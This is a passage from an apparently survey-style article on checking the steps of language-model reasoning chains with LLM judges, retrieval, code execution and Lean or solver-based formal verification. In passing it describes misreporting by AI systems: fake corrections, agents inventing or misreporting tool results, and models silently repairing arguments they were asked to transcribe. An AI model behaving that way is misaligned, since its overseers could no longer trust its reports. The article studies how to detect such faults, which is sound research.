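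| No rewrite, one call per original step with the whole solution in view | Finds fewer faulty steps; needs six runs to match one run of the ordinary judge |
| No rewrite, one call per original step with only that step and the problem in view | Worse still |

The rewrite is useful even without separate checks, and separate checks alone are not enough. Calibration matters more than the theory suggests. The calibration call reads the entire original proof, grades every step again and can report errors that the block checks missed. Translation also requires reading the whole proof, so the method still relies on long contexts for both steps.

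This method also takes many more calls than the ordinary judge, which needs only one per run. Hard2Verify proofs yield about ten modules each, so one run takes at least 22 calls: one to translate, ten to compare, ten to check and one to calibrate. The published curves compare the methods at equal numbers of runs, so they don't show how the ordinary judge would do with 22 times as many.

### When the rewrite changes the argument

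A model that splits an argument may also silently repair it, as Naik and colleagues saw LLM judges do. If it rewrote A2 as a division by 16, the block verifier would accept a correct step that the chain never contained. Barkallah and colleagues tell the translating model not to repair, strengthen or omit anything, and the rewrite is then checked against the original for such changes. But the same model does this check, and for a competition proof the procedure continues after three attempts even if the rewrite still differs.

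Distortions that introduce errors are easier to handle than those that repair them, because they lead to a reported fault that the calibration call can trace back to the original. When a distortion repairs an error, no fault is reported, so the calibration call can catch the original error only by finding it independently in the full proof.

A rewrite can also add an assumption. *VeryTrace* (2026) deliberately prompts the model to list the facts and steps behind each claim and to add any further assumptions the chain relies on. For Chain B, that could produce the premise "x is not zero". This is helpful if a later step checks where the premise comes from, but harmful if the verifier treats it as given. In the First Proof tests, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a call that compares the rewritten theorem with the original problem and rejects the rewrite if it adds a condition.

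### Where an error begins

Even with a faithful split, a verifier may reject a different step from the one that went wrong. For example, a verifier that has the year of Einstein's death, 1955, but not his age at death would accept C2 and reject C3.

Wang and colleagues give a medical example about a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 of the chain makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe genetic and immune factors, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV placed the error at step 5 rather than step 2.

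The PRO method checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it supports the next step. If a step follows from what came before but doesn't support the next step, the model splits both steps into smaller parts and checks again. If an inconsistency remains, the model proposes up to five places where it could have started, rewrites each one and tests whether the rewrite removes the problem. It then chooses the most likely origin.

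On medical chains with planted errors, PRO found the origin more often than GoV with all four models tested. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share of origins found rose from 28.9% to 38.2%, but the share of sound chains accepted fell from 80.4% to 72.4%. On GSM8K the gains were smaller, and there was no gain with Qwen2.5-32B. Wang and colleagues also prove that the extra question never delays the first alarm, which follows directly from the definitions because the question can only add alarms. The proof doesn't show that an earlier alarm is in the right place, and their ablation suggests that it often isn't. With the extra question and the finer splitting, but no final choice among candidates, Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 44.9% of flawed GSM8K chains, compared with 56.3% when it used none of the three components.

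### Abandoned attempts and self-corrections

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how often process reward models accept solutions with right answers, comparing solutions without errors to solutions with errors that were later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. Skywork's model accepted 93% and 59%, and Math-Shepherd's accepted 79% and 27%.

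Yang and colleagues label a step in such a chain incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new and sound approach. If Chain B continued "Wait, x could also be 0, and 0 = 0, so both are solutions", then B1 and B2 would be incorrect and the new step would be correct. A reward model trained on labels that a language model assigned by these rules reached a step-level F1 of 82.8, compared with 76.8 for the best alternative.

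A flawed step can get a good label if a rollout corrects the flaw. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) therefore uses a model to read the reasoning that follows a step and mark the step incorrect if that reasoning had to correct a flaw in it.

If corrected mistakes keep their bad labels, a verifier has to check whether the final answer still depends on a faulty step. A graph can represent this dependence. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes reasoning with backtracking as building a graph in which steps can add, change or delete claims. A state of the graph is faulty if it contains a claim that is false or doesn't follow from its premises. Deleting a mistaken claim and every claim that depends on it can therefore make the state sound again.

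The verifier still has to check that the model really withdrew the claim, because a "Wait" is poor evidence that the model has fixed anything. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflection after a first answer rarely changes that answer. *FoE* (2026) separates true corrections from refusals to correct and fake corrections. It found that true corrections become less common relative to the other two in the alternative solutions a model writes after its first.

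*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks withdrawals explicitly in logic puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning tasks. A language model translates each step into an operation, such as deriving a result, opening a case or closing one. An ordinary program then updates a tree of the results and open cases, and works out whether each branch can still lead to a solution. Leaving a branch is premature if it can still lead to one, and justified otherwise. In one puzzle, a process reward model flagged the step that correctly retracted a case but missed an earlier step that contradicted the case's assumption.

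Expert reviewers confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged, but only 9% of those that the process reward model flagged. They confirmed 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as abandoning a line of reasoning too early. The program also needs the exact rules of each task and a way to compute whether a solution is still reachable, which is rarely available for an open-ended proof.

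## Checking steps against documents and by running code

A verifier given only a step and its premises can check that C3 follows from C1 and C2, but to detect that C2 is false, it must rely on what its model learned about Einstein in training. A verifier can instead look for evidence outside the chain, by searching for documents about the step or running a program that recomputes its result.

### From a step to a verdict

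A check against documents usually has five stages:

1. A language model picks out the claims in a step that a source could confirm or refute.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the rest of the chain. "He died aged 86" becomes "Albert Einstein died aged 86".
3. A search program looks for passages about the claim.
4. A model compares the claim with each passage.
5. The verifier returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".

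With an encyclopedia as the source, Chain C gets these results.

| Step | What the search finds | Verdict from the source | Follows from earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: born in 1879 | Born in March 1879 | Supported | Nothing to follow from |
| C2: died aged 86 | Died in April 1955, aged 76 | Contradicted | No |
| C3: hence died in 1965 | Died in April 1955 | Contradicted, if checked as a fact | Yes |

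If the passage gives only the two dates, the comparing model has to calculate the age to detect that C2 is wrong.

### Counting supported facts

*FActScore* (2023) applies this procedure to longer texts, such as biographies. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and computes

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in y).

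Chain C scores 1/3 if each step counts as one fact. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusing to answer doesn't lower it. The measure covers precision but not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing only a few safe facts.

An average is also a poor way to judge a reasoning chain. *OpenFActScore* (2025) notes that the measure assumes every fact is equally important. If Chain C also mentioned seven true but irrelevant facts about Einstein, its score would rise to 80%, but its answer would still be wrong.

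SAFE, a later method, looks up each fact with Google instead of using a fixed source. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model, and the accompanying score adds a recall term based on how long people like answers to be. To stay within budget, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a program that searches Wikipedia. Across texts, its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts. Both methods are automatic, so these figures don't show how often either agrees with people.

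*FacTool* (2023) extends the procedure beyond general knowledge. It extracts claims, writes queries, sends them to a tool, collects the evidence and gives a verdict. The tool may be Google Search, Google Scholar or a code interpreter, so *FacTool* can check literature reviews, programs and calculations as well as facts. As Yin points out, a language model still reads the evidence and gives the final verdict on a fact.

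A process reward model can also take retrieved passages e as an additional input, so that the score of step t becomes

r_t = σ(f(x, s₁ … s_t, e)).

A retrieval-augmented PRM doesn't need to have memorised facts such as Einstein's age. But it can still misjudge a step if the retrieved passages are wrong or irrelevant, and training it requires steps labelled together with their evidence.

### REVEAL: facts and inferences

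*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset for testing how well verifiers check a step against evidence and judge its logic. Its main part contains 1,002 reasoning chains that three language models wrote in answer to 704 questions. Some questions are about sport, and others ask for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

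Annotators marked each step as a fact, an inference or both. For each factual step, a program retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs, and the annotators decided whether a paragraph fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it or did neither. They judged inferences as if all the stated facts were true. In one chain, Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, so Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct, as C3 would.

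About 77% of the chains contained a factual step that the evidence did not fully support, while only 18.5% contained a faulty inference. The language models therefore had more trouble with facts than with logic, but most of the verifiers were worse at checking logic than facts. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts.

| Verifier | Does the evidence support the step? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
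|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier trained on entailment | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2, prompted | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, prompted | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| FacTool | 71.1 | Not tested |
| Flan-UL2, prompted | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The T5 classifier had learned to decide whether one text implies another. It was the best at comparing steps with evidence, although it is much smaller than most of the other models. It was also the worst at judging inferences, and Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that such classifiers may not be suitable for judging validity without further training.

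The broader finding that skill at judging groundedness doesn't carry over to judging validity depends heavily on this one classifier. Among the four prompted models, those better at comparing evidence were at least as good as the others at judging inferences. A general model may therefore be good at both tasks, but a verifier trained for one needs a separate test on the other. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

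FacTool was given REVEAL's paragraphs instead of running its own searches, so its score of 71.1 measures only how well it compares claims with evidence. The human labels are also uncertain, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for inferences. Jacovi and colleagues put the 18% of chains with the least agreement in a separate set, which the scores above exclude.

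REVEAL's results also favor checking steps separately. When GPT-3 was given the evidence and judged a whole chain at once, its macro-F1 was 35.6. Combining its judgments of individual steps raised this to 71.9. For PaLM 2, the same change raised macro-F1 from 61.9 to 76.4.

### When a search misleads the verifier

A claim can be true even when the verdict is "not found". Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that the retrieved paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted, and 21 were true, so a verifier that rejected every unsupported step would have wrongly rejected about half of them. For 13 of the true steps, the paragraphs were relevant but a reader also needed other knowledge, for instance that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. For another six, the search returned irrelevant paragraphs.

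The rewriting stage can also fail. One of the 21 true steps mentioned "Brown", and the program did not expand this to "Jaylen Brown", so the search looked for the wrong thing. Distorting a claim can also cause a false step to be accepted. If extraction turned C2 into "Einstein died in old age", an encyclopedia would support it. Yin describes a similar problem with a mathematical checker that passed all 42 of its own tests. The language model being checked had divided the problem incorrectly, so the checker verified the wrong subproblems.

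A search may also find a page that repeats the error. A verifier that searches for "Einstein died aged 86" is more likely to find such a page than one that searches for "Einstein age at death". Finding several such pages adds little if they are copies of one another. *OpenFActScore* lists a second assumption of the original measure, that the source doesn't contradict itself. This is reasonable for one well-edited encyclopedia but not for the whole web.

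Some steps aren't clearly true or false. The annotators of REVEAL often disagreed about claims that involved averages or ranges, or that were hedged too little. For example, it is unclear whether a source that gives a range of school sizes supports the step "a typical school has 500 pupils". Searching also can't establish completeness, as Yin notes. It may confirm each side effect that a chain lists for a drug, but it can't prove that none are missing.

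### What a program can recompute

Running a program avoids some of these problems because the result of a calculation doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it. Three common checks work this way.

| What the program does | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates both sides of an equation | The two sides are equal | Whether the equation answers the question |
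| Runs code on test inputs | The outputs are right for those inputs | How the code behaves on other inputs |
| Repeats a call to a tool | The tool returns what the chain reports | Whether it was the right call to make |

A program that recomputes the arithmetic passes both A2 and C3, because 16/64 equals 1/4 and 1879 + 86 equals 1965. It would also pass the wrong step in the songwriting problem from *Generative Verifiers*, where the solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours. The quotient is 12, but the units don't match. To catch that mistake, the program would have to track the units along with the numbers, which requires extracting them correctly from the text.

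Tests on code have the same limit. A program that returns only 3 for the equation in Chain B would pass a test that substitutes its output into the equation.

Repeating a tool call can show that an AI agent invented or misreported a result. But the result may have changed, as with a flight price, and some calls, such as booking the flight, have effects that shouldn't be repeated. Developers can replay these calls in a saved copy of the environment. A replay doesn't show whether the agent chose the right call. If the user asked for flights in May and the agent searched for June, the replay will return the same June flights.

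### VerifiAgent: solving the problem again with tools

In *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025), a language model first lists the conditions in the question, splits the solution into steps and checks that the steps are complete and consistent. It then chooses Python, a search engine or a logic solver, uses it to solve the question itself, and compares its answer with the original one.

One example asks for the smallest n such that exactly half of the fractions 1/1, 1/2, …, 1/n have terminating decimals. The solution counted six such fractions for n = 10, called six "half of 10" and answered 10. On its first reading, the model accepted this step, writing that "each step logically follows from the previous one". Python then gave the right answer, 12, and the model rejected the solution.

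The table shows how often VerifiAgent judged solutions correctly, with GPT-4o both writing and checking them.

| Test set | Ordinary prompted judge | VerifiAgent without tools | VerifiAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 75% | 75% | 85% |
| ProverQA (logic) | 75% | 74% | 77% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 78% | 78% | 84% |

The tools mainly reduced false acceptances. On MATH, 25% of the solutions that VerifiAgent accepted without tools were wrong, compared with 14% when it used them. However, with tools it also accepted fewer of the correct solutions, 92% instead of 98%. VerifiAgent was least accurate on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. It judged only 61% of the answers correctly, and 44% of those it accepted were wrong.

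Han and colleagues also used VerifiAgent to decide when to stop sampling solutions. GPT-4o wrote solutions to each MATH problem until VerifiAgent accepted one, which took 1.5 solutions on average. This method reached 74.0% accuracy at $0.047 per problem, while a majority vote over ten solutions reached 73.5% at $0.175. On ProverQA the two methods cost about the same. A single attempt by OpenAI's o3-mini was more accurate and cheaper than either method on MATH, scoring 87.9% at $0.007 per problem.

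This part of VerifiAgent is an outcome check, because the tools produce a new answer. It should reject Chains B and C, since a Python solver would find x = 0 and a search would find 1955. For Chain A, Python would also return 1/4, so only the model's first reading could catch the error of cancelling the sixes.

A search may also confirm the facts in a reasoning chain without settling its conclusion. Another question was whether more people visit Taco Bell each year than Roy Rogers, a smaller fast-food chain. VerifiAgent found about 8,200 Taco Bell restaurants and just over 50 Roy Rogers restaurants, and accepted the answer "true". That is almost certainly right, but the search found no visitor numbers, so the model itself inferred which had more visitors from the restaurant counts.

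### AutoPyVerifier: learning a set of checks

Writing a checking program for each new task takes a lot of work. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) has a language model write the checks from outputs labelled correct or incorrect. The model proposes several sets of short Python functions that each return pass or fail. A rule in the code combines the results, usually by requiring an output to pass every check.

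The method then improves these sets over 20 rounds. In each round, it works on the set with the highest value of

F1 + α√(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − βm + γb.

Here T is the total number of times the method has picked any set, t is the number of times it has picked this one, and m is the number of functions in the set. b is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the incorrect ones, and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore favours sets that are accurate, small and balanced, as well as sets that the method has not yet tried to improve much. In one call, the model diagnoses the set's false acceptances and false rejections, and in another it writes up to three revised versions. The final sets contain one to six functions.

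The table gives F1 for the model that produced the best final set on each task. GPT-4.1 wrote the outputs used in the search, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote those scored in the last column.

| Task | Model that wrote the checks | First set | Final set | Final set, other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
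| ComplexFuncBench (tool calls) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

The last column is the fairer test, because the search chose the final sets by their scores on GPT-4.1's outputs. But the questions were the same in both cases, so the results don't show how well the checks work on new questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's checks for programming did not improve.

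The published checks for AIME also raise doubts about what the method learns. One requires the final answer to match a "reference answer". A language model extracts the values that the check functions need, but its published prompt contains only the task description, the question, the output and descriptions of the checks. If that model supplies the reference answer itself, the verdict depends on whether it solved the problem, even though the comparison runs in Python. The other two checks reject outputs that give several different final answers or look unfinished, for example because the word "try" appears 12 times or more. These features may be associated with wrong answers, but a sound solution can have them too. None of the three checks would detect the cancelled sixes in Chain A.

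The checks can still help a model revise its work. When GPT-4.1 had to run at least one of them on its draft, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, where a program can directly test many of the instructions. On AIME it rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or four more problems out of 60. Some of the improvement may come simply from giving the model a second look at its draft.

### Court cases

Legal reasoning needs both kinds of check, since a judgment may depend on the wording of a statute and the amount of compensation due. *LegalReasoner* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a step verifier on Hong Kong court cases. The verifier scores each step on whether it agrees with the facts and the law, whether it advances the argument, and how likely it is to lead to the court's actual decision. The lowest of the three scores becomes the step's score, so advancing the argument can't make up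 for a legal error.

When a step scores too low, the system classifies the error and tries to repair it. It retrieves statutes and precedents if the step misapplied a legal principle, traces the step back to the facts of the case if it contradicts them, and runs a Python script if the compensation looks wrong. The documents and programs mainly help correct steps that the trained verifier has already flagged.

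The full system correctly predicted whether the court supported the plaintiff in 80.3% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the same Llama model trained to predict judgments directly. This comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's effect, because the full system also learned to identify the points in dispute and to reason in steps. It also doesn't show how many of the flagged steps were wrong. The case descriptions may have given away the outcome, since GPT-4 could see the court's reasoning and judgment when it expanded them. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 and legal experts to check for such leaks.

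### Judging research agents

Research agents search for sources over many steps and write a report with citations. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests whether LLM judges detect faults in these agents' work. The researchers took records and reports from existing agents and had a language model insert one fault into each. A fault might be a citation to a source that doesn't support the claim, or a search that leaves out one of the user's conditions. Two annotators confirmed that each fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original.

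In the main test, a judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if the original gets the higher score. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the 140 pairs with reasoning faults, 54.5% of the 132 with tool faults and 47.5% of the 200 with faults in the report. A tie counts as a failure, so a success rate below 50% can still be better than chance. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 0% of the pairs with reasoning faults, probably because it nearly always gave both versions the same score.

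Some faults were much easier to detect than others. GPT-5.4 detected the wrong choice of tool in 10 of 11 pairs, but only 20 of 54 cases in which the agent cited a source that didn't support the claim or stated a fact that no source contained. Claude Opus 4.7 detected the most of these 54 cases, with 28.

When judges assessed a single step at a time, GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. But in this comparison, the judge was given the altered step. In practice, nobody knows in advance which step is faulty, so the judge would have to score every step and could raise a false alarm at each one. Judges that read the whole record were better at noticing that an agent had drifted off topic or had summarised its results without looking for gaps.

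A program could catch some of these faults without a judge. Opening a cited page shows whether it exists, and repeating a tool call can show whether the agent invented the result. A person or a model still has to compare the page with the claim to decide whether the page supports it.

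## Translating steps for solvers and proof assistants

A program that substitutes x = 3 into x² = 3x tests only one number. Formal tools can check whether a step holds for every number, but the step first has to be translated into a formal language, usually by a language model. A solver then searches for a case where the step fails, while a proof assistant checks a proof that the step always holds.

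### Searching for a counterexample

A solver takes a list of formulas and looks for values that make all of them true. To test a step, one gives it the premises together with the opposite of the conclusion. Chain B goes from x² = 3x to x = 3, so the solver looks for a real number x such that

x² = 3x and x ≠ 3.

The solver returns x = 0, which refutes the step. If the chain had stated that x is not zero, the solver would receive that as a third formula and find that no number satisfies all three, so the step would follow from its premises. FOVER uses the same kind of query to label steps in logic problems.

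Anyone can check a solver's counterexample by substituting it into the formula, but a report that none exists is harder to check because it usually depends on the solver's whole search being correct. Solvers can also stop without an answer, especially on formulas about all objects of some kind.

### Checking a proof

Lean, a widely used proof assistant, needs both a precise statement and a proof. With the missing premise added, the step in Chain B looks like this:

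```lean
theorem step_B (x : ℝ) (h : x * x = 3 * x) (hx : x ≠ 0) : x = 3 :=
  mul_right_cancel₀ hx h
```

The first line declares a real number x, names the two premises h and hx, and states the goal, x = 3. The second line is the proof, which applies the lemma that if a · b = c · b and b is not zero, then a = c. This lemma comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every finished proof, confirms that hx is a proof that x is not zero, that h has the form the lemma requires, and that the result is the stated goal.

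Chain B doesn't supply hx, so the lemma doesn't apply. No other proof can work either, because x = 0 is a counterexample. To refute the step in Lean, one proves that some real number x other than 3 satisfies x · x = 3 · x. Trying to prove x ≠ 3 from the equation would fail, since x = 3 also satisfies the equation.

Longer proofs usually consist of commands called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes how the theorem starts as a single goal and each tactic reduces a goal to simpler ones until none remain. Lean turns the tactics into a detailed proof for the kernel to check. A tactic that raises no error is sound even if a later one fails, so the error log shows where a faulty proof first goes wrong. Nobody has to trust a language model that writes the tactics, because the kernel rejects a proof that contains an error.

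### Four possible results

Most systems that check the steps of a reasoning chain this way follow the same procedure:

1. A language model chooses the premises that the step relies on and the goal it claims to reach.
2. The model writes them as a formal statement. This is autoformalization.
3. The proof assistant compiles the statement, and the model revises it if there are errors.
4. A prover, often a second model trained to write formal proofs, tries to prove the statement. Some systems also try to refute it.
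5. The kernel checks any proof, and the system returns a result for the step.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a chain concludes that it originally cost $36. The premises become "sale price = 14.40" and "sale price = 0.4 × original price", and the goal becomes "original price = 36". Lean's built-in arithmetic tactics can prove the goal from these premises.

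The result can depend on the choice of goal. For A2, the equation 16/64 = 1/4 is easy to prove, but the rule that one may cancel any digit shared by the top and bottom of a fraction fails for 13/36.

Writing the statement is also difficult. *TheoremBench* (2026) notes that proof assistants require exact types, variable declarations and references to library results, and that Lean's library keeps changing. *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark for theorem provers, describes language models' first drafts as "highly unreliable" at compiling. The model therefore receives the compiler's error messages and revises the statement until it compiles. A second model and a human expert then check the statement's meaning.

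A step can get one of four results.

| Result | What happened | What it establishes about the formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The kernel accepted a proof | The goal follows from the premises |
| Refuted | The system found a counterexample or proved the opposite | The goal doesn't follow from the premises, provided they are consistent |
| Not proved | The prover ran out of attempts | Nothing |
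| Not translated | No version of the statement compiled | There is no statement to assess |

A failed proof attempt does not show that the step is wrong. The prover may be too weak, the library may lack a lemma, or the translation may have left out a premise.

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, illustrate the difference between unproved and refuted claims. They used a program to translate 187 questions about small sets of facts and rules into Lean. Lean accepted proofs of 104 of the 105 claims that followed from the rules. But in problems with an essential rule removed, Lean refuted none of the 20 claims that the benchmark labelled false. Without the rule "A implies B", the fact A doesn't establish whether B is true or false.

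A solver could handle such a case better by describing a situation in which A is true and B is false. That would show that B doesn't follow from A, which is all that checking the step requires.

A verifier that checks only whether Lean finished normally would accept some steps that nobody has proved. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Bao and colleagues found that it then finishes without reporting a failure. Their program therefore treats any proof containing "sorry" as failed.

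### Safe: checking finished chains

Safe checks each step of a finished solution in Lean 4. GPT-4o gets up to three attempts to formalize a step, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, gets up to 16 attempts to prove it. Safe assigns the step one of four states: no check needed, not formalized, proved, or formalized but not proved. It doesn't try to refute steps, so a false step gets the same state as a true one that the prover failed to prove.

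Liu and colleagues ran Safe on 43,652 steps that Llama 3.1 had written for problems from the MATH dataset. Safe produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of the steps (71%) and proved 25,017 of those statements (81%), or 57% of all the steps.

Of the steps that Safe proved, 56.7% came from chains that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps that it formalized but couldn't prove. A failed proof is therefore only a weak sign of a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues don't reject a chain because of one. They train a very small neural network to predict from the sequence of states whether the answer is right, and combine its score with that of an existing PRM.

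The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems when each method chose among five solutions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 49.1% | 76.9% | 40.8% |
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 78.9% | 39.3% |
| Formal states only | 55.1% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 58.1% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM and an outcome reward model | 59.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
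| Safe (formal states and a PRM) | 60.0% | 80.4% | 52.4% |
| At least one of the five is right | 70.8% | 87.8% | 62.6% |

The formal states are clearly informative, since the small network receives only one of four symbols for each step and none of the text. But with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, combining two ordinary reward models does almost as well as Safe. Much of Safe's gain over a single PRM may therefore come from combining two different scores, whatever their source. The formal states make a clearer difference with DeepSeek-Math, where Safe leads by 2.3 points.

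### HERMES: checking while the model reasons

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model call Lean as a tool while it is solving the problem, because a check on a finished chain comes too late to stop the model from building on a mistake. One model formalizes the step, with up to four attempts, and another translates the result back into ordinary language to compare it with the original. A prover then tries to prove both the goal and its negation.

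HERMES returns one of three results to the reasoning model: the step was proved, it was refuted, or the check was inconclusive. The model can then continue, revise the step or proceed with caution. HERMES also stores the steps it has proved and adds the three most relevant ones as premises when it formalizes a new step. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.1, removing this memory lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 66.7% to 60.0%.

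The main results below use DeepSeek-V3.2. "Updated Safe" is Safe with the same formalizer and prover as HERMES.

| Test set | Single attempt | Majority vote of five | Updated Safe, best of five | HERMES, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.8% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| CollegeMath | 79.8% | 80.8% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| HARDMath2 | 25.6% | 26.1% | 30.3% | 33.6% |

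The 40% improvement that the paper reports on the AIME is relative. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points, from 15 to 21 of the 30 problems. The gain was smaller with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where two ordinary reward models matched HERMES on the AIME by choosing among five solutions.

Translation limited the results more than proving did. On HARDMath2, a set of difficult applied mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 15% to 17% when HERMES had one attempt to formalize each step, even when the prover had 16 attempts. With four attempts at formalization, it solved 24% to 32%.

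Ospanov and colleagues report that HERMES has a "coverage" of 87% on MATH and 76% on the AIME, meaning the share of formalized steps that the prover proved. The comparable figure for Safe is therefore 81%, not 71%. The comparison is still loose because the reasoning model in HERMES chooses which steps to check. It called the checking tool about 5.5 times per MATH problem and 10.4 times per AIME problem.

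### LeanSide: correct proofs marked wrong

Students' proofs are harder to formalize than a model's tidy steps because they are often incomplete or ambiguous. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates such proofs into Lean, checks each step and turns the compiler's messages into ordinary language. The researchers studied its use in an undergraduate linear algebra course, where students wrote 137 proofs over 23 sessions.

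Experts judged 56 of the proofs fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of these as containing an error and four as incomplete, so it failed to pass 27% of them. It rarely passed a flawed or incomplete proof.

LeanSide's error rate on single steps was much lower. It wrongly rejected 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully. But proofs averaged about eight steps, and if each step had an independent 4% chance of being wrongly rejected, 28% of correct proofs would contain at least one false rejection.

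Guo and colleagues found two main causes. LeanSide uses a fast prover with a prepared library of lemmas to return feedback quickly, and this library didn't cover every unusual but valid approach. Students also left out details that a human reader would fill in. If a student wrote P = UΣV without saying that these were matrices, the system might treat them as ordinary numbers and fail to prove the step.

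Even a justified rejection didn't always help the student. The experts found that only 61 of 97 error messages about single steps described what was wrong. Lean often reported a failure in a small inference that the student hadn't thought to write down.

### VeriCoT: reasoning from documents and common sense

Mathematical steps can draw on a library of definitions and proved results, but a step about tax or medicine may depend on a document, or on common knowledge that nobody has formalized. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) has a language model find these premises and translate them along with the steps, then uses the solver Z3 to check the logic.

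In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the chain includes the step that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver can't derive this from the birth year alone because it has no definition of age. The model therefore proposes the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, which together with Charlie's birth year implies the step. VeriCoT checks that the premise is consistent with what it has already accepted, since anything follows from a contradiction.

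If a step fails, VeriCoT reports one of three faults. "Contradiction" means that the accepted statements imply the opposite, "ungrounded" means that the model found no adequate premises, and "untranslatable" means that it couldn't express the step in the solver's language. The first two are easy to confuse. Given the premise that Charlie is at most 18, the step "Charlie is at most 15" would be ungrounded, because the premise leaves open whether he is, but the paper describes it as a contradiction.

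Chain C shows how strict such a check can be. The premises that Einstein was born in 1879 and died aged 86 do not prove that he died in 1965, because a person born in 1879 could still be 86 in early 1966. Most readers would accept the conclusion anyway, but the solver would need another premise, that Einstein had already had his birthday in the year he died.

The false step C2 might pass more easily if the question came without a biography. The model could then propose "Einstein died aged 86" as common knowledge, and C2 would follow from a premise identical to it. VeriCoT can use an LLM judge to check whether each premise is acceptable, which the solver can't do.

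Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write and translate the chains. The last column below follows from their figures for overall accuracy.

| Test set | Chains that passed | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

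A pass is strong evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles but only weak evidence on the biomedical questions, where three quarters of the chains fail. These figures don't show how many of the failed chains contained a real fault, because a chain can reach the right answer through an unsupported step.

Feng and colleagues also let the model revise failed chains using VeriCoT's feedback. This mostly made the model better at writing chains that pass. The share that passed rose by 8 to 15 points, but answer accuracy changed by less than 2 points on each test.

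### SymDiag: faulty reasoning or faulty translation

When a formal check fails, the fault may lie in the translation rather than in the reasoning. In *SymDiag*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to tell these faults apart by translating each chain twice into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. One version follows the text closely. For the other, they first restate each step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions.

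SymDiag then compares the facts, constraints and conclusions in the two versions. It attributes a failure to the translation if the versions differ greatly, or if the failure disappears after a harmless change such as renaming a variable. Otherwise it checks whether the premises are consistent and whether the step could be false while they are true. If the step could be false, SymDiag can report a counterexample that helps the model repair the chain.

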